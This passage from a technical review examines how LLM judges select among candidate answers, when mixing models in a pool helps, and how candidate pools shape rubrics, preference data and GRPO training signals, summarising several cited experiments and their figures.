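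Both the threshold and the judge's recovery, s, vary from pool to pool. In the earlier example, turning one of four answers into gibberish raised both from zero to 60 per cent, so there was no net gain. A judge's recovery on one pool therefore can't show whether it would exceed the threshold on another.

The formula also assumes that μ is the most a developer can get from the strong model, which is true only if its answers are too alike for choosing among them to help. If the best of its four answers instead averages 7.4, and the judge has the same s on both pools, mixing helps only when 6.5 + 1.3s is greater than 7.0 + 0.4s. This raises the threshold from 0.38 to 0.56. If the strong model's best answer also averaged 7.8, mixing would never help.

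The signal-and-error model gives a rough estimate of how much better a judge's pick is than the average answer. If quality and error are normally distributed, s equals the within-prompt correlation, and the best of four answers is about 1.03 standard deviations (SDs) above the average. If a judge has an error SD of 1 point, its pick from a single-model pool with a quality SD of 0.5 is 0.23 points above the pool's average. In a mixed pool with a quality SD of 1.5 and an additional style error of 1 point, the gain is 1.12 points. Mixing then improves the pick as long as it lowers the average by less than about 0.9 points. If the new answers differ only in style, the gain is 0.17 points, so mixing makes the pick slightly worse even when the average stays the same.

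### An experiment with 42 tasks

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 tasks, divided equally among coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, mathematics and logic, reasoning, science, and summarising. For each task, they collected three answers at a temperature of 0.7 and turned them into one final answer in one of three ways:

- A panel of judges (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model) compared the answers in pairs and picked the best.
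- The three generators voted for the best answer.
- Claude Sonnet read all three answers and wrote a new one, a method known as synthesis.

The same panel then compared the final answer with a separate answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the panel rated the two equally good. The last column gives the results when two judges outside the panel repeated the comparison.

| Generators | Method | Win rate, panel | Win rate, outside judges |
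|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus three times | Judges | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges | 0.929 | 0.726 |

The judges' pick from the mixed pool did better in the panel's verdicts than their pick from three Opus answers on 38 of the 42 tasks, and equally well on the other four. It beat synthesis on all 42. Maryanskyy and colleagues conclude that developers should use a mix of models and select one of their answers instead of blending them.

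### How much of the result holds up

The panel both picked the answers and graded them, which inflates the win rates. A panel that likes headings, for example, would pick the answer with the most headings and then prefer it to Opus's answer for the same reason. With outside judges, the mixed pool's lead over an even result fell by almost two thirds, from 0.310 to 0.111, but the mixed pool still did better than the three Opus answers. A third outside judge, GPT-4o mini, called a tie in 99.6 per cent of its comparisons, so the table leaves it out. No people rated the answers.

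The panel's judges also differed on how much better the mixed pool was. Sonnet's verdicts gave it a win rate of 0.958, GPT-5-mini's 0.756 and DeepSeek's 0.595, and the average kappa between the judges was 0.095. Lopsided verdicts partly explain the low kappa, because two judges who both nearly always prefer the same side will often agree by chance. If Sonnet and GPT-5-mini called no ties, they would agree by chance on about 73 per cent of tasks, which makes a high kappa hard to reach. For the three Opus answers, the average kappa was 0.667, but this mostly reflects ties. Sonnet's and GPT-5-mini's win rates there were 0.500 and 0.518, about what they would be if both called nearly every comparison a tie.

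A more serious problem is that Opus is the only baseline. If these judges prefer GPT-5.4's or Gemini's answers to Opus's, a mixed pool would beat Opus even though a single answer from the preferred model would do just as well. The μ in the threshold formula should be the average of the best single model, and the experiment doesn't establish which model that was. Maryanskyy and colleagues leave this comparison to future work.

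The experiment also doesn't measure M, O or s, so it can't test the threshold s*. A pilot with eight tasks estimated s* at about 0.57, but the voting result suggests it could be much lower. If each generator voted for its own answer, as research on self-preference suggests it might, every vote was a three-way tie and the winner was random. A random answer from the mixed pool would then be about as good as one from Opus, so M would roughly equal μ, s* would be close to zero, and any judge better than chance would gain from the pool.

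The highest win rate came from replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Haiku, a cheaper and weaker model. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one stand out, but they label this comparison exploratory because they hadn't planned it. The gain could also have come from removing GPT-5.4, or from adding a second Anthropic model to the pool when the panel of judges included an Anthropic model. If a judge scores each answer separately, a bad answer can't help it choose between two good ones. Counting how often each model's answer won would show whether the judges were picking better answers or merely avoiding GPT-5.4's.

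### Do one model's answers offer anything to choose between?

The case for mixing is strongest if a single model's answers are interchangeable. The outside judges called a tie in all 756 of their comparisons involving the three Opus answers, and Maryanskyy and colleagues take this as evidence that those answers are interchangeable. A habit of calling ties doesn't fully explain the result, because GLM-5, one of the outside judges, tied 50.3 per cent of its comparisons overall, which implies about 38 per cent in the other four conditions. But the tasks included poems and stories, and three stories sampled at a temperature of 0.7 are unlikely to be equally good, so the judges may have missed differences that a reader would notice.

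People find it somewhat harder to choose between answers from related models. Maryanskyy and colleagues cite 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Users called a tie in 34.9 per cent of comparisons between models of the same family and 28.8 per cent of those between models of different families. In 3,355 human judgments from MT-Bench, the tie rate was 31.9 per cent for models of similar strength and 20.9 per cent for models of different strength. All the comparisons were between different models, so they don't directly measure how alike two samples from one model are.

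Landesberg tested a true single-model pool, with four answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers, and GPT-5.2 provided the reference scores. Recovery was 2.2 per cent, and the judge picked the best answer 27.4 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. These results fit the assumption, but 24 prompts are too few for a firm estimate, and a weak judge could also produce low recovery.

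The 5,000-prompt experiment points to the judge. Its four answers also came from closely related sources: two from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from Llama 405B. When five other judges scored answers to a sample of 500 prompts, their recovery varied widely:

| Judge | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
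| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In the example with a threshold of 0.38, three of these judges would gain from the mixed pool and two would lose, if their recovery stayed the same.

Other experiments show that choosing among one generator's answers can help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that best-of-N selection improved the generator's responses to medical and science questions. The judges had a rubric for each question, which gave them specific differences to look for. Ji and colleagues' judge also did far better than random choice among one model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Opus's answers to open-ended tasks may have been hard to tell apart, but that isn't true of single-model pools in general.

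### Scoring answers or comparing them

How a developer asks for a verdict can affect recovery as much as the choice of judge. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge used so few scores that its top-scoring answer tied with at least one other on 99 per cent of prompts, and the choice between them was random. In a test on 7,000 pairs, having the judge compare answers directly removed most of these ties, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. The overall figures were raised by 500 pairs that set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful one.

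The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers per prompt. The judge either scored each answer separately or compared all six pairs. Landesberg also estimated the result of comparing only four pairs, which would bring the amount of computation closer to that of scoring.

| Judge | Recovery, scoring | Recovery, six pairs | Recovery, four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (100 prompts) | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
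| GPT-5 (40 prompts) | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing all six pairs of four answers used more than twice as many tokens as scoring them and gave worse picks. The samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery from scoring was far above its 21 per cent in the main experiment, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. An analysis of 3,741 prompts found the opposite, with recovery at 51.3 per cent from comparisons and 20.7 per cent from scores, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. A developer choosing among four answers should therefore test both methods on pools of four.

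Results on pairs can also overstate how well a judge will do on larger pools. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents. The judges were less accurate at picking the verified answer from a pool with four to seven flawed alternatives than at choosing between it and one alternative at a time. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since each extra alternative is another chance for an error.

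Comparison may have a further advantage in mixed pools, because it seems to reduce judges' preferences for particular models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculated how reliably a single judge could rank AI systems if it had unlimited questions:

highest possible reliability = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + variance from judges favouring different systems)

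More questions can't raise this limit, because a judge that favours a system does so on every question. When judges scored answers one at a time, the limit was between 0.600 and 0.792 on three public benchmarks. When they compared answers, it was 0.986. The gap is partly due to weak and outdated judges. With only six current judges, the lowest limit for scoring was 0.798. These figures describe rankings of whole systems, not of answers to one prompt. In comparisons, a system also won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair should be judged in both orders.

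Scoring each answer several times is another way to break ties. In a 500-prompt test, Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, which cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 per cent. Accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent. Repeating the scores for just the top two answers, and only when they were close, gave 51.0 per cent accuracy with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

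All of these tests concern choosing among answers to the same prompt. A developer who filters a whole dataset also needs scores that are comparable across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This can't change which answer to a prompt scores highest. But when they kept the top 30 per cent of all answers, the subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. An overall correlation is therefore still informative for filtering, even though it is misleading for best-of-N selection.

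### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

The longest-running dispute over mixing models is about synthesis, in which a model combines several answers into one. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six open-weight models answer each question, gave all the answers back to the models to improve on, and had one model write the final answer. With three rounds, Mixture-of-Agents had a length-adjusted win rate of 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5 per cent for GPT-4o. In a two-round version, the win rate was 61.3 per cent with one answer from each of the six models and 56.7 per cent with six answers from one model.

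Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same six models. Their method, Self-MoA, sampled all six answers from the strongest model, WizardLM. Its win rate was 65.7 per cent, against 59.1 per cent for the mixed version. It also matched the three-round mixed version with about half as many model calls.

The choice of single model explains most of this disagreement. The earlier comparison appears to have used Qwen1.5 110B, because a separate test of that model gives the same figure of 56.7 per cent. In the separate test, WizardLM's answers led to 63.8 per cent, higher than the 61.3 per cent for all six models. On its own, WizardLM won 53.1 per cent of comparisons, while the six models averaged 37 per cent, so mixing replaced most of the best model's answers with much weaker ones.

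Li and colleagues also measured the effects of quality and diversity separately, using about 70 combinations of models and temperatures on each of three tests. Final accuracy improved by 2.6 to 4.7 points when the generators' average accuracy rose by one standard deviation, and by 1.4 to 2.8 points when diversity did. More diversity helped when average quality stayed the same, as the threshold formula predicts, but a loss of quality could easily cancel the benefit.

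Mixing answers from different models compared best with using a single model when the models were equally strong or had different specialities. Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both answered about 66 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Answers synthesised from three responses by each model were right 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for six Qwen responses and 71.3 per cent for six Llama responses. Another test used three models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics respectively. Two of the 13 mixtures beat the best all-round model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Using the right specialist for each subject beat every mixture by at least 2.7 points, but a developer has to know the subject and the best model for it in advance, which a mixture doesn't require.

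### Selecting an answer or writing a new one

Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that both sides of the dispute could be right. They argue that synthesis blends good answers with bad ones, so its selector quality is about zero and a mixed pool yields only its average quality. Having a judge select one answer instead would reverse the result. Maryanskyy and colleagues also claim that neither earlier study varied the method of combining answers.

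Both studies did vary it. Wang and colleagues had the model that wrote the final answers pick one of the existing answers instead, and synthesis did clearly better. Li and colleagues tried having a model choose the answer most consistent with the rest:

| | Six models | WizardLM six times |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | 59.1% | 65.7% |
| Selection by consistency | 53.8% | 60.2% |

The single-model pool won by about 6.5 points with both selection and synthesis. But selection relied on consistency, which is a poor guide to quality, so a capable judge might do better. Synthesis can also exceed a pool's average, since the six models had an average win rate of 37 per cent and synthesis from their answers won 59 per cent.

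The poor result for synthesis in the 42-task experiment may have more to do with the model that combined the answers. Claude Sonnet rewrote answers by Opus, a larger model from the same developer, and the panel compared the result with Opus's own work. When Wang and colleagues had different models combine the same six answers, win rates ranged from 41.5 to 61.3 per cent.

Unlike selection, synthesis can also produce an answer better than any in the pool. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports cases in which every sampled answer was wrong and the synthesised answer was right. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by rubric, synthesis from one model's samples beat every selection method tested. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) argues that a model trained to select can do as well as synthesis, and cites earlier work in which synthesised answers were often copies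 of one of the inputs. Selection is also easier to train, because developers can check the candidate answers once in advance, whereas every synthesised answer needs a new check.

The measured benefit of variety depends on what the varied pool is compared with. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) gave a model three candidate answers to each of 200 research questions and had it write a final answer. For comparison, Kim also gave the model one candidate alone and one candidate repeated three times.

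| Candidates from | No candidates | One candidate | One candidate repeated | Three different candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 46.5% | 45.2% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| Stronger models | 46.5% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

The weaker models scored 2.7 points higher with three different candidates than with one candidate repeated, but 3.7 points lower than with one candidate shown once. They did best with no candidates at all. With the stronger models, a single candidate raised accuracy by 8.8 points, and replacing it with three different ones added another 6.7. The stronger models could also reason at far greater length before answering, so their advantage wasn't due only to the models themselves.

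## Choosing answers for rubrics and preference data

Developers also use candidate pools to build judges. They compare sampled answers to work out what a rubric should reward, and they label pairs of answers to train reward models or to train a language model directly. A misleading difference between these answers then affects both the original ranking and how the finished rubric or model treats every later answer.

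### Refining a rubric with the two best answers

A rubric based on the question alone often can't separate good answers from very good ones, because both meet all the obvious criteria. *Chasing the Tail* describes a way to find the missing criteria:

1. A language model writes a first rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria.
2. A judge scores every answer in the pool against the rubric.
3. A model looks for differences between the two highest-scoring answers, and adds or rewrites criteria to capture them.
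4. The judge scores the pool again, and the process repeats with the new top two.

In one example, the question described a girl with pain at the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a network of veins behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric gave 2 points for saying the patient needs urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and 1 point for noting the clot may affect other nerves. Only one answer met these criteria, so the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

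To test the method, the researchers built several versions of each rubric and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 health questions with each version as the reward. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pool had 16 answers per question from 16 leading models. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

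The last two columns of the table show how often each rubric picked the same answer as GPT-4.1 in a separate test on 1,000 prompts. The strong answers in this test came from Qwen3-8B and the weak ones from Qwen3-8B-Base. Ties count as errors, so an accuracy below 50 per cent isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers |
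|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Better answers raised the health win rate by 4.1 points, three more rounds of refinement added 4.9, and a more varied pool added 3.0. Variety added only 0.7 points in finance and 0.4 to 1.0 on general questions, which could be chance. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so the win rates partly measure how well the trained model learned GPT-4.1's preferences. But the HealthBench scores, which use doctors' criteria, improved too.

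*Chasing the Tail* attributes the gains to better accuracy on strong answers. The table supports this for the gains from stronger answers and extra rounds, but not for the gain from variety. Variety lowered accuracy on strong answers from 49.2 to 47.9 per cent and raised it on weak ones from 68.9 to 69.8 per cent, and both changes are small enough to be chance. The test pairs also came from single models, so they may not show how well a rubric handles more varied answers. It is unclear why variety helped.

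### Why errors among the best answers cost most

Reinforcement learning ideally weights each answer's probability by e^(reward ÷ β), so the trained model mostly gives the kinds of answers that the judge scores highest, and the judge's errors on those answers do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* calculates the effect by assuming that both the quality of the original model's answers and the judge's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

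Suppose β is 0.1. With a perfect judge, the trained model's answers have an average quality of 0.90. Suppose also that one flawed judge reverses the order of the worse half of the answers but ranks the better half correctly, and another reverses only the better half. Both judges get 75 per cent of pairs right, but the model trained with the first still averages 0.90, while the model trained with the second averages 0.60.

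By the paper's calculations, a judge that correctly ranks the top 40 per cent of answers is nearly as useful as a perfect one, even if it gets the rest wrong. These calculations leave out errors caused by style, because they assume that equally good answers always get the same score. A judge that overrates long answers would place some mediocre long answers in the top group.

### Checking criteria against a weaker model

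A weak model's answers can still help to test a rubric. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use them to check that each criterion favours better answers. For each question, they sample five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama 3.1 8B, then calculate:

strong–weak edge = share of the strong model's answers that pass − share of the weak model's answers that pass

If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak answers meet a criterion, its edge is 0.47. A negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing.

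A model drafts five rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria from the other drafts and for any requirements in the question that the rubric missed. It also writes deliberately bad answers and answers intended to satisfy the whole rubric, then adds criteria for any faults the rubric overlooked. Finally, it removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy.

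Tkachenko and colleagues used the finished rubrics to rank answers by eight other models, and compared the results with rankings from experts' rubrics. The average correlation across four test sets was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative method. A Qwen3.5-9B model trained with Rubricon's rubrics also scored about 0.03 higher on 500 new HealthBench questions than one trained with the alternative's rubrics. In a test against human preferences, Rubricon's rubrics had no clear advantage.

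The strong–weak comparison contributed only part of the improvement. In the first round, using it to choose among the five drafts raised the correlation with experts from 0.359 to 0.364. Adding criteria based on deliberately bad answers raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.388, and removing criteria at the end raised it from 0.395 to 0.408.

The edge can also be misleading because it reflects any consistent difference between the two models. If GPT-5.1 uses headings more often than Llama, a criterion that asks for headings will have a positive edge even if headings don't make an answer better. The same problem can affect preference data made from two models' answers.

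### Treating the stronger model's answer as better

Developers usually build preference data by having a judge rank answers from several models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tried a cheaper method. They sampled one answer from a small model and one from an even smaller model in the same family, and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred.

Geng and colleagues trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without needing a separate reward model. Using answers from Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, they raised the average score of an 8B model, Tülu 3 SFT, from 57.2 to 63.4 on 11 benchmarks. The standard Tülu 3 data, for which GPT-4o had ranked answers from much stronger models, raised it to 63.0.

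The size rule agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 80.5 per cent of pairs. Having GPT-4o relabel the pairs didn't improve the average score.

A simpler experiment shows how a model can learn from answers no better than its own. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over those with two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference, toward more headings, and went far beyond the number in either answer. This extrapolation helps when the answers differ in quality, but it can be harmful when they differ only in style.

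### Learning the source instead of quality

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that using the same two generators for every pair turns their habits into clues about the label. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 40 per cent. If the models write independently, the accuracy of guessing the preferred answer from headings alone is:

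accuracy = 1/2 + (difference between the two rates) ÷ 2

Here it is 70 per cent, and collecting more pairs from the same two models won't reduce it.

A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows what training does with such a clue. In the ideal result of DPO, an answer's new probability is proportional to:

original probability × (probability among preferred answers ÷ probability among rejected answers)^(1/β)

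If β is 1 and headings are the only difference, the odds of using headings become six times as high, so a model that used them in half its answers would use them in 86 per cent. Developers often set β at 0.1 or lower, which makes the ideal change much larger, though training usually stops before reaching it.

With real generators, an answer's length and formatting can strongly indicate which model wrote it. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82 per cent of pairs, whereas the preferred answer was longer in only 55 per cent of pairs in the judge-ranked dataset that Curci and colleagues used for comparison. Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of similar length, but a classifier that saw only the formatting of their mathematics answers could still separate preferred from rejected ones with an AUC of 0.83. For another pair of generators, the AUC was 1.

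Curci and colleagues then kept the questions from the judge-ranked dataset but replaced the answers. They tested five fixed pairs of generators and a pool of nine generators divided into three tiers by benchmark scores. With the pool, they drew each question's two answers from different tiers and labelled the one from the higher tier as preferred. The table shows the change in each trained model's average score, in percentage points.

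| Trained model | One fixed pair (average of five) | Nine generators | Original data, ranked by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Data from nine generators did better than the average fixed pair for three of the four models, and better than the best of the five fixed pairs for only two, but it never did as well as the judge-ranked data. Variety may not explain the whole gain, because the nine-generator data also used different generators and a different labelling rule from the fixed pairs. A dataset that mixed seven of the eight models from the fixed pairs, and still labelled by size, improved on the average pair by at most 0.4 points.

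Models trained with a fixed pair learned to distinguish preferred from rejected answers much more accurately than models trained with the judge-ranked data, yet their benchmark scores improved less. This would happen if they had learned to recognize an answer's source instead of its quality. But Curci and colleagues didn't remove the style clues and train again, so the evidence is indirect. They also didn't test the generators or the trained model that had given Geng and colleagues their best result.

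Adding generators weakens a clue to the label only if each model's answers are sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected within each subject. If model A always wins in mathematics and always loses in law, its habits cancel out overall but still predict the label in each subject. A judge can prefer the weaker model's answer when it is better, but the judge's own style preferences can introduce new clues.

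Reward models can have the same problem. In another experiment from *Chasing the Tail*, researchers trained a reward model on pairs of answers from the model they wanted to improve, then used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting model had a health win rate of 26.8 per cent and a HealthBench score of 0.304. Adding an equal number of pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the win rate to 30.7 per cent but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. The paper suggests that the extra pairs taught the reward model superficial features that GPT-4.1 favoured. Rubrics refined with great and diverse answers did better on both measures.

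### How large should the gap be?

A judge mislabels more pairs when the answers are close in quality, so a developer can make the labels more accurate by keeping only pairs with a large difference in quality.

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) selected a tenth of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in this way. Models trained on that tenth had win rates 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on the full set. A large measured gap may come from a scoring error, so Deng and colleagues combined two estimates, one from a reward model and one from a small model trained on a sample of the data. The two estimates were only weakly correlated, but combining them would not correct for a preference for long answers that affected both.

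A larger quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from different pairs of Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on two of the datasets made the model worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, and even the rejected answers were much better than the trained model's own. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs, so the model may have unlearned good behaviour.

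Pan and colleagues used scores from a reward model to separate the effect of the preferred answer's quality from that of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Keeping the preferred answers and choosing worse rejected ones widened the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 points, but raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 28.4 to 29.2 per cent. Improving the preferred answers by 3 points while keeping the gap at about 1.4 raised the win rate from 21.3 to 28.4 per cent. Earlier work they cite found that pairing the best sampled answer with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

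Geng and colleagues trained the same model and found that improving the preferred answers further helped little once they were as good as the model's own answers. The two results are compatible if Pan and colleagues' weaker preferred answers were worse than the model's own. In either case, adding weak answers only to widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers soon stops helping. A varied pool is more useful if it supplies a better preferred answer.

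Some developers require both a high-quality preferred answer and a large gap between its score and the rejected answer's. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel*, Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers from each of three similarly strong models that can interpret images. The models scored one another's answers, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They kept a pair only if the better answer scored at least 0.85 and the gap was at least 0.75. The lowest possible score was 0.2, so the gap rule alone required the better answer to score at least 0.95. Over three rounds, average scores on 15 benchmarks rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

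A reward model can also learn from the size of the quality gap between two answers. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024), GPT-4 labelled how much better each preferred answer was, and training pushed the reward model to separate the two answers' scores by a matching amount. This improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

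### Why tied answers give no training signal

In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt several times and learns from how each answer's score compares with the others:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here are the advantages for four groups of four answers:

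| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8.1, 8, 8, 8 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

When all four scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard software sets the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that such a group then contributes nothing to learning from the reward. Only the penalty for departing from the original model remains, if the developer uses one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that, as expected, this penalty dominated the updates when a model was trained on 190 mathematics problems that it had got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts.

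Ties become common as a model improves. If it answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, four answers will all get the same mark 66 per cent of the time. With 16 answers, this falls to 19 per cent. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows that, for answers marked only right or wrong, the upper limit on the signal is highest when half are right.

The last row of the table shows that a lead of 0.1 points on a ten-point scale produces the same advantages as the difference between a right answer and three wrong ones, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. If the four answers are equally good, that lead is the judge's error, and the model is trained strongly on it. A narrow quality spread therefore gives a misleading signal unless the judge returns ties, which give no signal.

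*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several remedies for ties, including replacing tied groups with new samples and skipping prompts that will probably produce ties. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) instead adds a reward for answers that differ from the others. This restores a training signal in a tied group, but the signal comes entirely from variety. If all four answers about apixaban wrongly recommend 5 mg, the most unusual one earns the highest reward.
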